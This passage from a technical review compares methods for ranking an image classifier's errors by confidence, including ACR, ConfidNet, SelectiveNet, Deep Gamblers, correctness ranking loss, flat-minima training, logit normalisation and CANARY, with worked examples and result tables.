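The second part of ACR penalises the network when its combined prediction is less confident than the prediction from one modality alone. The researchers had found this pattern 22% to 52% more often among errors than among correct predictions. With confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the separate modalities and $c$ for the combination, the penalty is

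$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0,\,c_1-c)+\max(0,\,c_2-c)\right].$$

If the video alone gives a confidence of 0.9, the optical flow 0.5 and the combination 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. The network can reduce it by raising the combined confidence or lowering the video confidence. The paper argues that when the combined prediction is wrong, the ordinary loss rules out raising the combined confidence, so the network learns to lower the confidence of the overconfident modality.

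The theoretical argument for the penalty is weaker. It rests on a theorem that extra information cannot increase uncertainty about the class, but this holds only on average. Suppose the true probability of running given the video is 0.9. The sound will raise this probability for some clips and must lower it for others, because the average over all possible sounds is still 0.9. A perfect classifier would therefore sometimes be less confident with the sound than without it, and the penalty would still apply.

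The measurements support the method better than the theorem does. The penalty lowered the average confidence of wrong predictions on all four datasets, for example from 0.80 to 0.63 on HMDB51, and slightly raised that of correct ones. On HMDB51, the two parts of ACR contributed about equally:

| Training on HMDB51 | AURC | Failure AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.56 | 88.28 | 86.20 |
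| Penalty only | 24.48 | 90.32 | 86.77 |
| Swapped features only | 25.11 | 90.55 | 86.43 |
| Both (ACR) | 19.97 | 92.02 | 87.23 |

Higher accuracy explains only about a third of ACR's improvement in AUGRC on HMDB51 and about a fifth on Kinetics-600, so on these datasets ACR improved the confidence ranking more clearly than OpenMix usually did. On HAC, higher accuracy explains about 70% of the improvement.

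Including synthetic examples mattered more than their exact type. When the team set random feature values to zero instead of swapping features, failure AUROC was still 91.24%. Random noise gave 90.82%, but its AURC was no better than that of the penalty alone.

The penalty's weight made a larger difference. The best weight, 2, was also the largest tested. Halving it raised AURC from 19.97 to 23.11, which removes most of ACR's lead over OpenMix on HMDB51.

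The team also applied ACR to still images by pairing artistic pictures with photographs of the same kinds of objects. AURC fell by about half, from 30.24 to 15.38. Accuracy rose from 86.03% to 91.51%, while failure AUROC rose only from 86.63% to 87.79%. By the AUGRC formula, more than 90% of the improvement came from higher accuracy.

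## Learning from mistakes, training history and flat minima

A network can also learn to rank its errors from the ordinary training set, without outliers or generated images. ConfidNet trains a second network to assess the first one's predictions, while SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers give the classifier an option to abstain. Their abstention scores have ranked errors less accurately than the plain softmax scores of the same trained networks. Correctness ranking loss (CRL) uses a record of which training images the network repeatedly misclassified. Flat-minima methods change only how the optimiser updates the weights. They have the strongest evidence, having matched OpenMix on CIFAR-100 without extra images.

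### ConfidNet and the true class probability

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues start from the true class probability (TCP), which is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It can't be computed at test time, when the correct class is unknown. For the child in the suit, the classifier gives 0.844 to "adult" and 0.114 to "child", so the MSP is 0.844 but the TCP is only 0.114. For the adult in the swimming costume, both are 0.51. Unlike the MSP, the TCP ranks the correct prediction above the wrong one.

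Switching from MSP to TCP cannot make the ranking worse. If the prediction is correct, the true class is the predicted class and the two scores are equal. If it is wrong, the TCP cannot be higher than the MSP. Correct predictions therefore keep their scores, while the scores of errors fall or stay the same. A TCP above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction, and one below $1/K$ guarantees a wrong one. The scores of errors and correct predictions can overlap only between those values.

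ConfidNet tries to estimate the TCP from the image. It takes the features that the classifier has already computed, passes them through a few more layers and outputs a number $\hat{c}(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared distance to the TCP, which is known for labelled images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{c}(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)^2$$

The classifier stays fixed, so its accuracy cannot change. Corbière and colleagues give ConfidNet its own copy of the feature layers so that the features can adapt to estimating confidence. The follow-up paper, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve its estimates.

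With unlimited data, a squared loss leads to the average of its target. For one image, that average is the sum of $P(k \mid x)\,p_k(x)$ over the classes, where $P$ is the true class probability and $p$ the classifier's. Here it is for four invented images:

| Image | MSP | True chance that "adult" is right | Expected TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Child in a suit | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
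| Blurred adult | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Adult in a swimming costume | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

ConfidNet could separate the first three images, which the MSP cannot. But it would still rank the blurred adult above the swimmer, even though the prediction for the swimmer is much more likely to be right. Training with a simpler target, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, would lead the score to the true probability that the prediction is right. Franc and colleagues proved that this probability is the best possible score for a fixed classifier.

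Corbière and colleagues also tried the simpler target and a loss that compares pairs of predictions, but they preferred the TCP. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a later account of ConfidNet, reports that ConfidNet detects failures better with the TCP as its target when the training set contains very few errors. A TCP of 0.55 marks a correct prediction as a close call, whereas the simpler target is 1 for every correct prediction.

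### Too few errors to learn from

The graded target only partly solves the problem. A classifier that gets 99.9% of 50,000 training images right makes only 50 mistakes on them. On the other 49,950 images the TCP equals the MSP and is usually close to 1, so ConfidNet mostly learns to copy the score it was meant to replace. Training it on 5,000 held-out images instead would provide 250 mistakes at an error rate of 5%, but the classifier would lose a tenth of its training data.

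Because of this shortage of errors, the usual comparisons use VGG-16, and Zhu and colleagues collect the published results in their 2024 paper. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet raised failure AUROC from 91.18% to 92.05%, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points. A version with a "steep slope" loss, intended to help the second network generalise, reached 92.22%, and another, trained on artificial splits into training and test data, reached 92.31%. An ensemble of ordinary networks reached 92.15%. These gaps are too small to show that the successors improved on ConfidNet.

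The same comparison cannot be used to judge ConfidNet against newer methods, because the VGG-16 results that Zhu and colleagues report for flat-minima training are identical, down to the standard deviations, to those they report for OpenMix in the earlier paper. At least one set must be mislabeled, so neither is usable until someone reruns the experiment.

*Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) also trains a confidence network to predict the TCP, but its classifier learns a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of a single set. The paper reports better failure prediction than earlier methods on image classification, but the gain may come from the different classifier rather than the confidence network.

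Vision-language classifiers make many errors that a second network can be trained on. CLIP, the best known, turns an image and each class name into lists of numbers called embeddings, and picks the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's. It needs no training on the user's classes, so it makes many mistakes on the user's labelled images.

ViLU, which Lafon, Karmim and colleagues presented in 2025, does this. Its input includes the image, the predicted class name and a mixture of all the class names, weighted by their relevance to the image. The names matter because a photograph of a husky is easy to classify if the other classes are cats and cars, but hard if one is "wolf". ViLU drops the TCP and trains directly on whether the prediction was right or wrong, weighting the two groups to balance them. This fits the argument above, since the graded target loses its advantage once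 errors are common.

Lafon and colleagues report clear gains over earlier methods on ImageNet and on large collections of captioned web images. The comparison with CLIP's own confidence is slightly unfair, because ViLU learns from labels that CLIP never used. Those labels could instead have been used to make the classifier more accurate.

### Training the option to decline

SelectiveNet, from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), trains the classifier and the selector together. The user names a target coverage $c$, and a selection output $g(x)$ between 0 and 1 decides how much each image counts. The main part of the loss is

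$$\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda\,\max(0,\; c - \bar{g})^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the classification loss on image $i$, $\bar{g}$ is the average selection and $\lambda$ is 32. A further output classifies every image, so that the shared features do not come to depend only on the selected ones.

Take four images with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and a target coverage of 0.9. If the network selects the first three fully and the fourth with weight 0.2, the weighted loss is 0.31 and the penalty for missing the target adds 0.32, for a total of 0.63. Selecting all four fully gives a total loss of 0.65. Selecting the fourth with weight 0.6 meets the target exactly and gives 0.50, the lowest of the three. The network thus learns to reject as much as the target allows, starting with the hardest images. A user who wants a different coverage should ideally train another network.

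Deep Gamblers, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), treats classification as a bet. The network divides its probability among the $K$ classes and a reserve, and the loss is

$$-\ln\left(p_y + \frac{p_{K+1}}{o}\right)$$

where $p_{K+1}$ is the reserve and $o$ is the payoff for a correct bet. Suppose the child in the suit gets 0.10 for "child" and 0.30 for the reserve. With a payoff of 2, the loss is 1.39, compared with 2.30 if the reserve did not count. Holding something back therefore pays when the network is likely to be wrong. At test time, a large reserve means low confidence.

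In principle, the reserve adds no new information. With a payoff of 2, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best reserve is twice the true probability of error, up to a maximum of 1. Apart from ties at the maximum, sorting images by it gives the same order as sorting by the largest true class probability, as in Chow's rule. Any advantage over the MSP would have to come from how real networks train.

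Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) tested where the advantage comes from in *Towards Better Selective Classification*. They trained networks with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and the related self-adaptive training, then ignored the selection outputs and ranked predictions by the largest class probability. This worked better than the methods' own selectors at all coverages and on all the datasets they tried, and it required no extra computation.

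They conclude that these methods did well because they train better classifiers, and that the selectors reduced their performance. Their results also improved when they added a term that makes the network's predictions more confident, whereas label smoothing makes them less confident. In the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, neither ConfidNet nor Deep Gamblers consistently beat the plain softmax.

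The finding is also relevant to OpenMix, which has a reject output but leaves unclear whether the softmax should include it. Feng and colleagues did not test OpenMix, but their results favour leaving that output out.

### Correctness ranking loss

A network that ends up with no training errors still made many along the way. CRL, which Moon, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps count of them. For each training image $i$, it records $c_i$, the share of epochs so far in which the network classified the image correctly. It then asks the confidences $\kappa_i$ to follow the same order. For a pair with $c_i > c_j$, the loss is

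$$\max\big(0,\; (c_i - c_j) - (\kappa_i - \kappa_j)\big)$$

and for a pair with equal records it is zero. Training adds this to the ordinary cross-entropy.

Suppose that after 40 epochs the network has correctly classified a sharp photograph of an adult 38 times and the child in the suit 22 times. The proportions correct are 0.95 and 0.55, so CRL penalises any confidence gap below 0.40. If the current confidences are 0.98 and 0.90, the gap is 0.08 and the loss is 0.32. Training then raises the confidence for the adult and lowers it for the child until the gap is wide enough, whereas cross-entropy alone would drive both towards 1.

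CRL compares each image only with the next one in the shuffled batch. For a batch of 128, this takes 128 comparisons rather than the 8,128 needed to compare every pair, so it adds little computation.

Early mistakes affect an image's record less as training continues. An image that the network got wrong for 20 epochs and right afterwards has a record of 0.5 at epoch 40 and 0.9 at epoch 200, so the gap that CRL requires between it and an image that was always right shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. Counting only recent epochs would not solve this, because late in training nearly every image would have a perfect record.

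In the 2024 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, CRL raised failure AUROC on all three networks on both CIFAR datasets, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point. The AUGRC formula accounts for both changes. On CIFAR-10, the resulting AUGRC (multiplied by 1,000, as below) improved from 6.9 to 5.9 on ResNet110, stayed at 3.5 on the WRN and worsened from 4.8 to 5.0 on DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose slightly, AUGRC improved on all three networks.

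CRL did badly with unbalanced classes. When Zhu and colleagues added it to LA, the method for unbalanced data, AURC on CIFAR-10 worsened from 62.1 to 63.8 and accuracy fell. They suggest that networks learn rare classes poorly, so correct predictions in those classes get low confidence and look like errors. CRL could plausibly reinforce this by lowering confidence on images from rare classes, which the network gets wrong more often during training because those classes are rare.

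### Reliable overfitting

Zhu and colleagues reported in their 2022 paper on confidence calibration that a classifier's ranking of errors can get worse during training while its accuracy is still improving. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy kept rising to the end, but failure AUROC peaked earlier and then fell. They call this reliable overfitting and report that it also occurs with other networks and datasets. Stopping early keeps the better ranking but leaves accuracy much lower.

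Failure AUROC can fall without confidence estimates getting worse, because the set of errors also changes during training. For example, suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 test images. If half of the errors have a failure AUROC of 1 and the other half 0.85, the overall figure is 0.925. If further training corrects the easily detected half and gives those images confidence typical of correct predictions, the figure drops to 0.85, although the remaining errors are as easy to detect as before. AUGRC improves from 11.8 to 8.4.

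That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because with the flat-minima methods, failure AUROC kept rising until the end of training and final accuracy was also higher. A more accurate network does not necessarily make errors that are harder to detect. The pattern also fits the observation by Guo and colleagues that test cross-entropy worsens late in training.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation, weight averaging and FMFP

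A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In one dimension, let the loss near the minimum be $\tfrac{1}{2}h w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum. Moving 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if $h$ is 1 and by 0.5 if $h$ is 100.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat minima by training against the worst nearby weights. For weights $\theta$ and training loss $L$, each step first moves uphill by a small distance $\rho$, computes the gradient there and then applies it to the original weights:

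$$\hat{\epsilon} = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta + \hat{\epsilon})$$

with $\alpha$ as the learning rate. This needs two gradients per step, so it roughly doubles the computation.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) needs much less computation. It keeps the weights moving around a minimum, saves them at intervals and averages the saved values. If one weight has the values 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9 at three checkpoints, the final network uses 1.1. The averaged weights tend to lie near the middle of a wide basin.

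FMFP, short for Flat Minima for Failure Prediction, is the combination that Zhu and colleagues propose. It begins from an ordinary network at epoch 120 of 200, continues with SAM steps and averages the weights along the way. The result is a single network with the plain MSP as its score, so predictions cost nothing extra. These are the ResNet110 results from the 2024 paper, with AUGRC calculated from the formula:

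| Training | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-10 failure AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 AUGRC | CIFAR-100 AURC | CIFAR-100 AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.52 | 90.13 | 94.30 | 6.9 | 89.05 | 65.2 |
| CRL | 6.60 | 93.59 | 93.63 | 5.9 | 77.45 | 59.5 |
| OpenMix | 6.31 | 92.09 | 94.89 | 5.1 | 73.84 | 55.4 |
| SAM | 4.93 | 94.15 | 94.78 | 4.3 | 74.09 | 56.7 |
| SWA | 5.79 | 93.77 | 94.10 | 5.2 | 69.01 | 54.2 |
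| FMFP | 5.33 | 94.07 | 94.36 | 4.7 | 67.08 | 53.0 |

On CIFAR-10, FMFP barely changed ResNet110's accuracy but raised its failure AUROC by almost 4 points, so nearly all of the improvement comes from better ranking. On CIFAR-100, higher accuracy explains about two thirds of FMFP's AUGRC improvement on each network, compared with at least three quarters of OpenMix's. FMFP and OpenMix were almost level on CIFAR-100 with the WRN (30.7 and 30.8) and DenseNet (42.8 and 43.0). When results are this close, FMFP is the better choice because it avoids the work of assembling 300,000 clean outliers.

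FMFP also worked with unbalanced classes, where CRL had failed. Adding it to LA on CIFAR-10 cut AURC from 62.1 to 47.8 and raised accuracy from 79.0% to 81.4%. OpenMix did better in that test, with an AURC of 38.1.

Ranking improved less on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A ResNet-50's failure AUROC rose from 86.2% to 87.7%, but a ResNet-18's rose only from 86.5% to 86.9%, not much more than the variation between runs. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points for the ResNet-50 and 1.5 points for the ResNet-18.

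### Does flatness explain the improvement?

Zhu and colleagues base their argument on the confidence margin, the difference in confidence between the predicted class and the second most likely class. A correct prediction with a wide margin changes only if the weights change a lot. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights overturn few correct predictions, so those predictions should have wide margins. They therefore conjecture that the gap in confidence between correct and wrong predictions is larger at flat minima, and in their measurements FMFP widens that gap.

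This argument doesn't explain why errors would become less confident, since a wrong prediction with a wide margin is just as stable when the weights change. SAM uses only the training loss, and by the end of training the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, so flatness gives little direct information about mistakes on new images. Zhu and colleagues address this by suggesting that flat minima rely less on misleading features, such as the suit, which would make the network less sure that the child is an adult. This is plausible, but it is a separate hypothesis, and a network that ignored the suit completely might not make the mistake at all.

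The 2024 paper adds a theoretical bound. With random noise $v$ added to the weights $w$, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_v[L(w+v)] \le \hat{L}(w) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_v[\hat{L}(w+v)] - \hat{L}(w)\Big) + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $L$ is the expected error on new data, $\hat{L}$ the error on $n$ training images and $\alpha$ here sets the size of the noise. The middle term measures flatness: the less the noise raises the training error, the lower the bound. Zhu and colleagues infer that flat minima give a classifier closer to the ideal one, whose probabilities would suit Chow's rule.

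The bound limits average error and does not cover how confidence ranks the errors. It is also too loose to explain these results. With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is at least 0.068, or 6.8%, regardless of the noise, while the ordinary ResNet110's total error rate on CIFAR-10 is only 5.7%.

Flatness is also hard to measure. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten can leave every prediction unchanged while making the minimum look far sharper. Since two classifiers that make identical predictions can differ in flatness, flatness itself cannot determine how well a classifier ranks errors.

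The benefit of weight averaging has a simpler explanation than flatness. A network with averaged weights behaves somewhat like an average of several networks, and Kim, Koo and Hwang found that averaging the predictions of separately trained networks worked best overall in their benchmarks. Checkpoints tend to agree on easy images and disagree on hard ones, so averaging lowers confidence on the hard ones. This could account for SWA, but not for SAM, which also works without weight averaging. A fairer test of the flatness account would compare networks of equal accuracy and check whether the flatter ones rank their errors better.

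### Which parts are worth combining

SAM and SWA each lowered AURC in every setting that Zhu and colleagues tested, and combining them as FMFP usually lowered it further. In the 2022 paper, which held out a tenth of the training images and used a different learning-rate schedule, FMFP had the lowest AURC in six of eight settings. The two exceptions were on CIFAR-10, where SAM alone did better with ResNet110, as it did again in the 2024 paper, and SWA alone did better with ConvMixer. The combination clearly helped on CIFAR-100 with ConvMixer, where AURC was 77.0 with ordinary training, 69.7 with SWA, 64.5 with SAM and 57.2 with both.

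Since OpenMix changes the training data and the other methods change the loss or the optimiser, Zhu and colleagues also combined them. These are the AURC values on CIFAR-10:

| Training | ResNet110 | WRN | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.52 | 4.76 | 5.66 |
| CRL | 6.60 | 3.99 | 5.71 |
| CRL with OpenMix | 4.48 | 2.02 | 4.02 |
| FMFP | 5.33 | 2.28 | 4.09 |
| FMFP with OpenMix | 3.94 | 1.70 | 3.58 |

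The combined methods did better every time, but OpenMix seems to help mainly by raising accuracy. On the WRN, adding it to FMFP raised accuracy from 96.55% to 97.33%, while failure AUROC rose from 95.71% to 95.90%, which is about the variation between runs. By the AUGRC formula, more than 90% of the improvement came from making fewer errors. When OpenMix was added to CRL on ResNet110, about three quarters of the improvement came from higher accuracy. FPR95 is the exception. It fell from 25.2% to 18.8% when OpenMix was added to FMFP on the WRN, so OpenMix may still help a user who rejects only a few predictions. The table doesn't include FMFP with RegMixup, which would show whether the outliers were necessary.

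SURE, which Li, Chen and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in 2024, is close to that missing row. It trains with RegMixup, CRL, SAM and SWA together and needs no outliers. It also replaces the last layer with one that compares the directions of the image features and the class weights but ignores their lengths. Li and colleagues report that the full combination predicted failures consistently better than any of its components alone, across several datasets and networks. It also did well on corrupted images, wrong labels and unbalanced classes.

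The full recipe beats each ingredient alone, but that does not show that all five are needed. SAM and SWA have the strongest case because they improve the ranking with little loss of accuracy. RegMixup mainly improves accuracy, which could offset what CRL loses on CIFAR-10. CRL is the first ingredient to question because it has trouble with unbalanced classes. Removing one ingredient at a time from the full recipe, and reporting accuracy and failure AUROC separately, would show which ones are needed. Another later recipe, Average of Pruning, combines weight averaging with removing some of the network's connections. It was designed for detecting unknown classes, but Zhu and colleagues note that it also helps with misclassified images.

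Averaging alone may provide much of the benefit. Zhu and colleagues averaged the weights of the ResNet110 checkpoints produced after epoch 100. On CIFAR-10, AURC fell from 9.52 to 5.46, almost as low as FMFP's 5.33, and the two had nearly the same AUGRC. On CIFAR-100, AURC fell from 89.1 to 70.3, compared with 67.1 for FMFP. A more selective version, which favours checkpoints that improve accuracy, made the network slightly more accurate but slightly worsened the ranking of its errors. Anyone who already saves checkpoints during training can test the plain average before trying SAM or collecting outliers.

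## Confidence scores computed after training

Some methods keep a trained classifier's weights and compute a different confidence score from its logits or features. Predictions and accuracy stay the same, so failure AUROC alone is enough to compare the scores. One score, which uses a form of logit normalisation, ranks errors much better than the MSP on networks where the MSP does unusually badly. On other networks, most alternatives do no better than the MSP, and several do much worse.

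### Temperature scaling and the ranking

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax. It is meant for calibration, so users normally choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, repeat the common claim that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by MSP unchanged. That is true with two classes, because the MSP then depends only on the difference between the two logits. With three or more classes, the order can change:

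| Image | Logits for adult, child, dog | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult or child, certainly not a dog | 2, 1, −10 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| Adult, with weak signs of both other classes | 2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.752 | 0.552 |

At very low temperatures only the strongest rival class matters, so the ranking follows the margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits. The margin is 1 for the first image and 1.8 for the second. At very high temperatures the MSP is approximately

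$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_{\max}-\bar{z}}{KT}$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar{z}$ the average one. The ranking then follows the gap between the two, which is 4.3 for the first image and 1.2 for the second.

In practice, the reordering has little effect on error detection. In their paper on calibration, Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature on held-out images and found that error detection got worse. They then chose the best temperature on the test images themselves, which would not be possible in real use, and the improvement was negligible. Kalita and Singh measured an average failure AUROC of 87.6% both with and without temperature scaling, over 48 runs with convolutional networks.

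### Logit normalisation

Temperature scaling uses the same divisor for every image. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) got much larger gains from a divisor that depends on the image. It tested many scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, some of which were very accurate but surprisingly poor at detecting their own errors. In an extreme case, EfficientNet-V2-XL with the MSP had a selective risk of at least 5% at every coverage, and at low coverage, rejecting more predictions raised the risk.

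One of the best scores was also among the simplest:

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{z_{\max}-\bar{z}}{\lVert z-\bar{z}\rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The numerator is the quantity that determines the ranking at very high temperatures. The denominator measures the overall size of the logits after their mean is subtracted, so doubling every logit leaves the score unchanged. The exponent $p$ controls how much the largest values contribute to that size.

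To tune the score, the user tries several values of $p$ on labelled images that the network did not train on and keeps the one with the lowest AURC. A small set is enough because $p$ is the only number to choose. With at most one labelled image per class (1,000 for ImageNet), the largest reduction in normalised AURC was 62%. Normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.

Most of the 84 networks gained considerably. After tuning, EfficientNet-V2-XL could accept 55.3% of images at a 2% error rate, which it previously could not reach at any coverage. ViT-L/16, which had the highest failure AUROC in an earlier benchmark, could accept 61.9% at that error rate with its plain MSP. A tuned network's accuracy almost entirely determined its selective classification performance, so a user choosing between two tuned networks can usually take the more accurate one. The networks with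 the most to gain were therefore those whose MSP ranked errors worse than expected from their accuracy.

Cattelan and Silva associate underconfidence, which label smoothing tends to cause, with the networks that tuning can repair. The repair is consistent with Xia and colleagues' finding that, in networks trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions tended to have a larger top logit than correct predictions with the same MSP.

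Suppose a smoothed network outputs logits of 2, −1 and −1 for an ordinary adult, and 4, 1.7 and −5.7 for the child in the suit. It predicts "adult" both times with an MSP of 0.91. With $p=2$, the sizes of the two logit vectors are 2.45 and 7.17, so the normalised scores are 0.82 and 0.56, and the error now ranks below the correct prediction. Because the MSPs are equal, the top logit leads its rivals by a similar amount in both cases, and that lead is a smaller share of the top logit when the logit is larger.

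After ordinary training, the top logits hardly differ at a given MSP, so normalisation has no such pattern to correct. It could also do harm, because it discards the length of the logit vector. LogitNorm, which fixes that length during training, made errors harder to detect. A user should therefore compare the tuned score with the MSP on further held-out images before switching.

### DOCTOR, entropy and scores designed for outliers

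In the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues compared the MSP with four other scores on the same trained networks. DOCTOR was designed for misclassification detection, and the other three for OOD detection. The table gives failure AUROC in percent:

| Score | What it measures | CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CIFAR-10, WRN | CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100, WRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest probability | 90.13 | 93.14 | 84.91 | 88.50 |
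| DOCTOR | sum of squared probabilities | 90.15 | 93.13 | 84.94 | 88.41 |
| Maximum logit | $z_{\max}$ | 85.00 | 90.60 | 77.73 | 85.62 |
| Energy | $\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | 84.72 | 90.47 | 76.80 | 85.05 |
| ODIN | MSP at a high temperature, after a small change to the image | 79.45 | 74.70 | 68.95 | 81.02 |

DOCTOR differs from the MSP only in how it treats the probability assigned to the other classes. (Cattelan and Silva show that a second version of DOCTOR is equivalent to the MSP.) For example, predictions with probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but DOCTOR ranks the first as more confident because its squared probabilities add up to 0.52, compared with 0.44 for the second. The gap between the two largest probabilities would give the opposite ranking. If the probabilities are accurate, both predictions have a 40% chance of being wrong, so neither ranking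 helps detect errors.

Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is low when one class has nearly all the probability, so low entropy means high confidence. It detects errors about as well as the MSP. In the CIFAR-10 experiment in *ShiftGuard*, the two had failure AUROCs of 92.33% and 92.30%. Kalita and Singh found entropy slightly worse on average, at 87.0% against 87.6%, but slightly better on retinal scans.

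Energy and the maximum logit rank errors worse because they mostly measure how strongly an image resembles any known class. The MSP compares the classes with each other, as a short identity shows:

$$\ln \text{MSP} = z_{\max} - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The MSP thus depends on the difference between the maximum logit and the energy score, which neither one measures alone. Suppose a photograph of a teenager gets logits of 8 for adult, 7.5 for child and 0 for dog, while a photograph of an ordinary adult gets 4, 0 and 0. The energy scores are 8.5 and 4.0, so energy ranks the teenager far higher. That is sensible for OOD detection, since the teenager clearly belongs to one of the known classes. But the network barely separates adult from child for the teenager, so the MSP is only 0.62, compared with 0.96 for the ordinary adult.

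ODIN raises the temperature and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the largest probability. At a very high temperature, it should rank inputs much as the maximum logit does, so the pixel changes probably cause much of its further decline. The comparison does not test the two steps separately.

### CANARY: adding a signal from the features

Scores based on distances between images in the network's feature space can do even worse. Shin and Kim tested two such scores from OOD detection on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using altered and unusual ImageNet pictures. The scores had failure AUROCs of 42% and 49%, no better than chance. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, keeps the MSP as the main signal and adds only the part of the distance that the MSP does not reflect.

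Shin and Kim note that the MSP condenses 768 feature values into one number, so around any image, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions leave it almost unchanged. They acknowledge that this would be true of any single score, and so shows only that the features could contain more information about errors. Their experiments suggest that most of the obvious candidates add little to the MSP. Measuring distance within the predicted class, instead of over the whole training set, raised the failure AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the MSP.

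CANARY works as follows:

1. Take the features of all correctly classified training images, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and discard those directions.
2. For a new image, measure the distance in the remaining directions to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert the MSP and the distance into percentiles $s_m$ and $s_r$ among correctly classified validation images, so that a high value means a confident or a typical image.
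4. Use $w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$ as the confidence score, with the weight $w$ that gives the best failure AUROC on validation images.

For example, one prediction has an MSP percentile of 0.5 and a distance percentile of 0.02, and a second has percentiles of 0.4 and 0.6. With $w = 0.7$ their scores are −1.66 and −0.79, so the first prediction ranks lower despite its higher MSP, because its image is unusual. With $w = 0.95$ the scores are −0.85 and −0.90, and the first prediction ranks higher, as it would by MSP alone.

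Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks under 77 conditions each: 15 kinds of image damage at five levels, a set of naturally difficult photographs, and a set of drawings and other renditions. CANARY matched or beat the MSP on E-AURC in 382 of the 385 cases, and its largest loss in failure AUROC was 0.02 percentage points. Its average gains were small. The table shows three of the networks, with the MSP first and AUGRC multiplied by 1,000.

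| Network | Weight on the MSP | Failure AUROC (%) | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 85.37 → 85.45 | 98.2 → 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 85.31 → 85.76 | 96.1 → 95.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 83.18 → 84.06 | 155.3 → 153.3 |

The gains were largest where the MSP ranked errors worst on clean images. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning, the one with the better MSP gained 0.08 points and the other gained 0.42. Fine-tuning may also have changed the features, so this comparison does not prove that the quality of the MSP determines the gain.

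The count of 382 is less impressive than it looks because the cases are far from independent. For each network, 75 of the 77 conditions are damaged copies of the same ImageNet validation images. CANARY also chooses its weight using clean copies of those images, although a single weight leaves little room for overfitting. A high weight on the MSP keeps the two rankings close, so large losses are unlikely in any case.

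A more important gap is that CANARY was not compared with Cattelan and Silva's logit normalisation. CANARY beat 19 other scores on average, with one near-tie. The networks that normalisation improves are those with an unusually weak MSP, so it might have matched or exceeded CANARY's gains without storing any features, whereas CANARY stores about 0.6 GB of them for ViT-B/16. CANARY also cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, as the child in the suit might.

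### ShiftGuard and the opposite result

*ShiftGuard* reports that adding a feature distance made error detection much worse in an experiment with one ResNet-18, which classified 92.92% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The distance is between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. A logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 separate images to predict errors, combined this distance with the MSP and entropy.

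| Score | Failure AUROC (%) | AURC (× 1,000) | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.3 | 8.6 | 8 |
| MSP and entropy | 92.4 | 8.6 | 8 |
| Distance | 82.2 | 18.5 | 48 |
| All three | 88.1 | 13.6 | 34 |

Most of the loss in error detection was among the confident predictions. At 90% coverage, the score with all three signals accepted 286 errors, only slightly more than the 283 accepted with the MSP. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 3.5 to 4.9 points for the loss in failure AUROC relative to MSP and entropy, so the choice of test images does not explain the loss.

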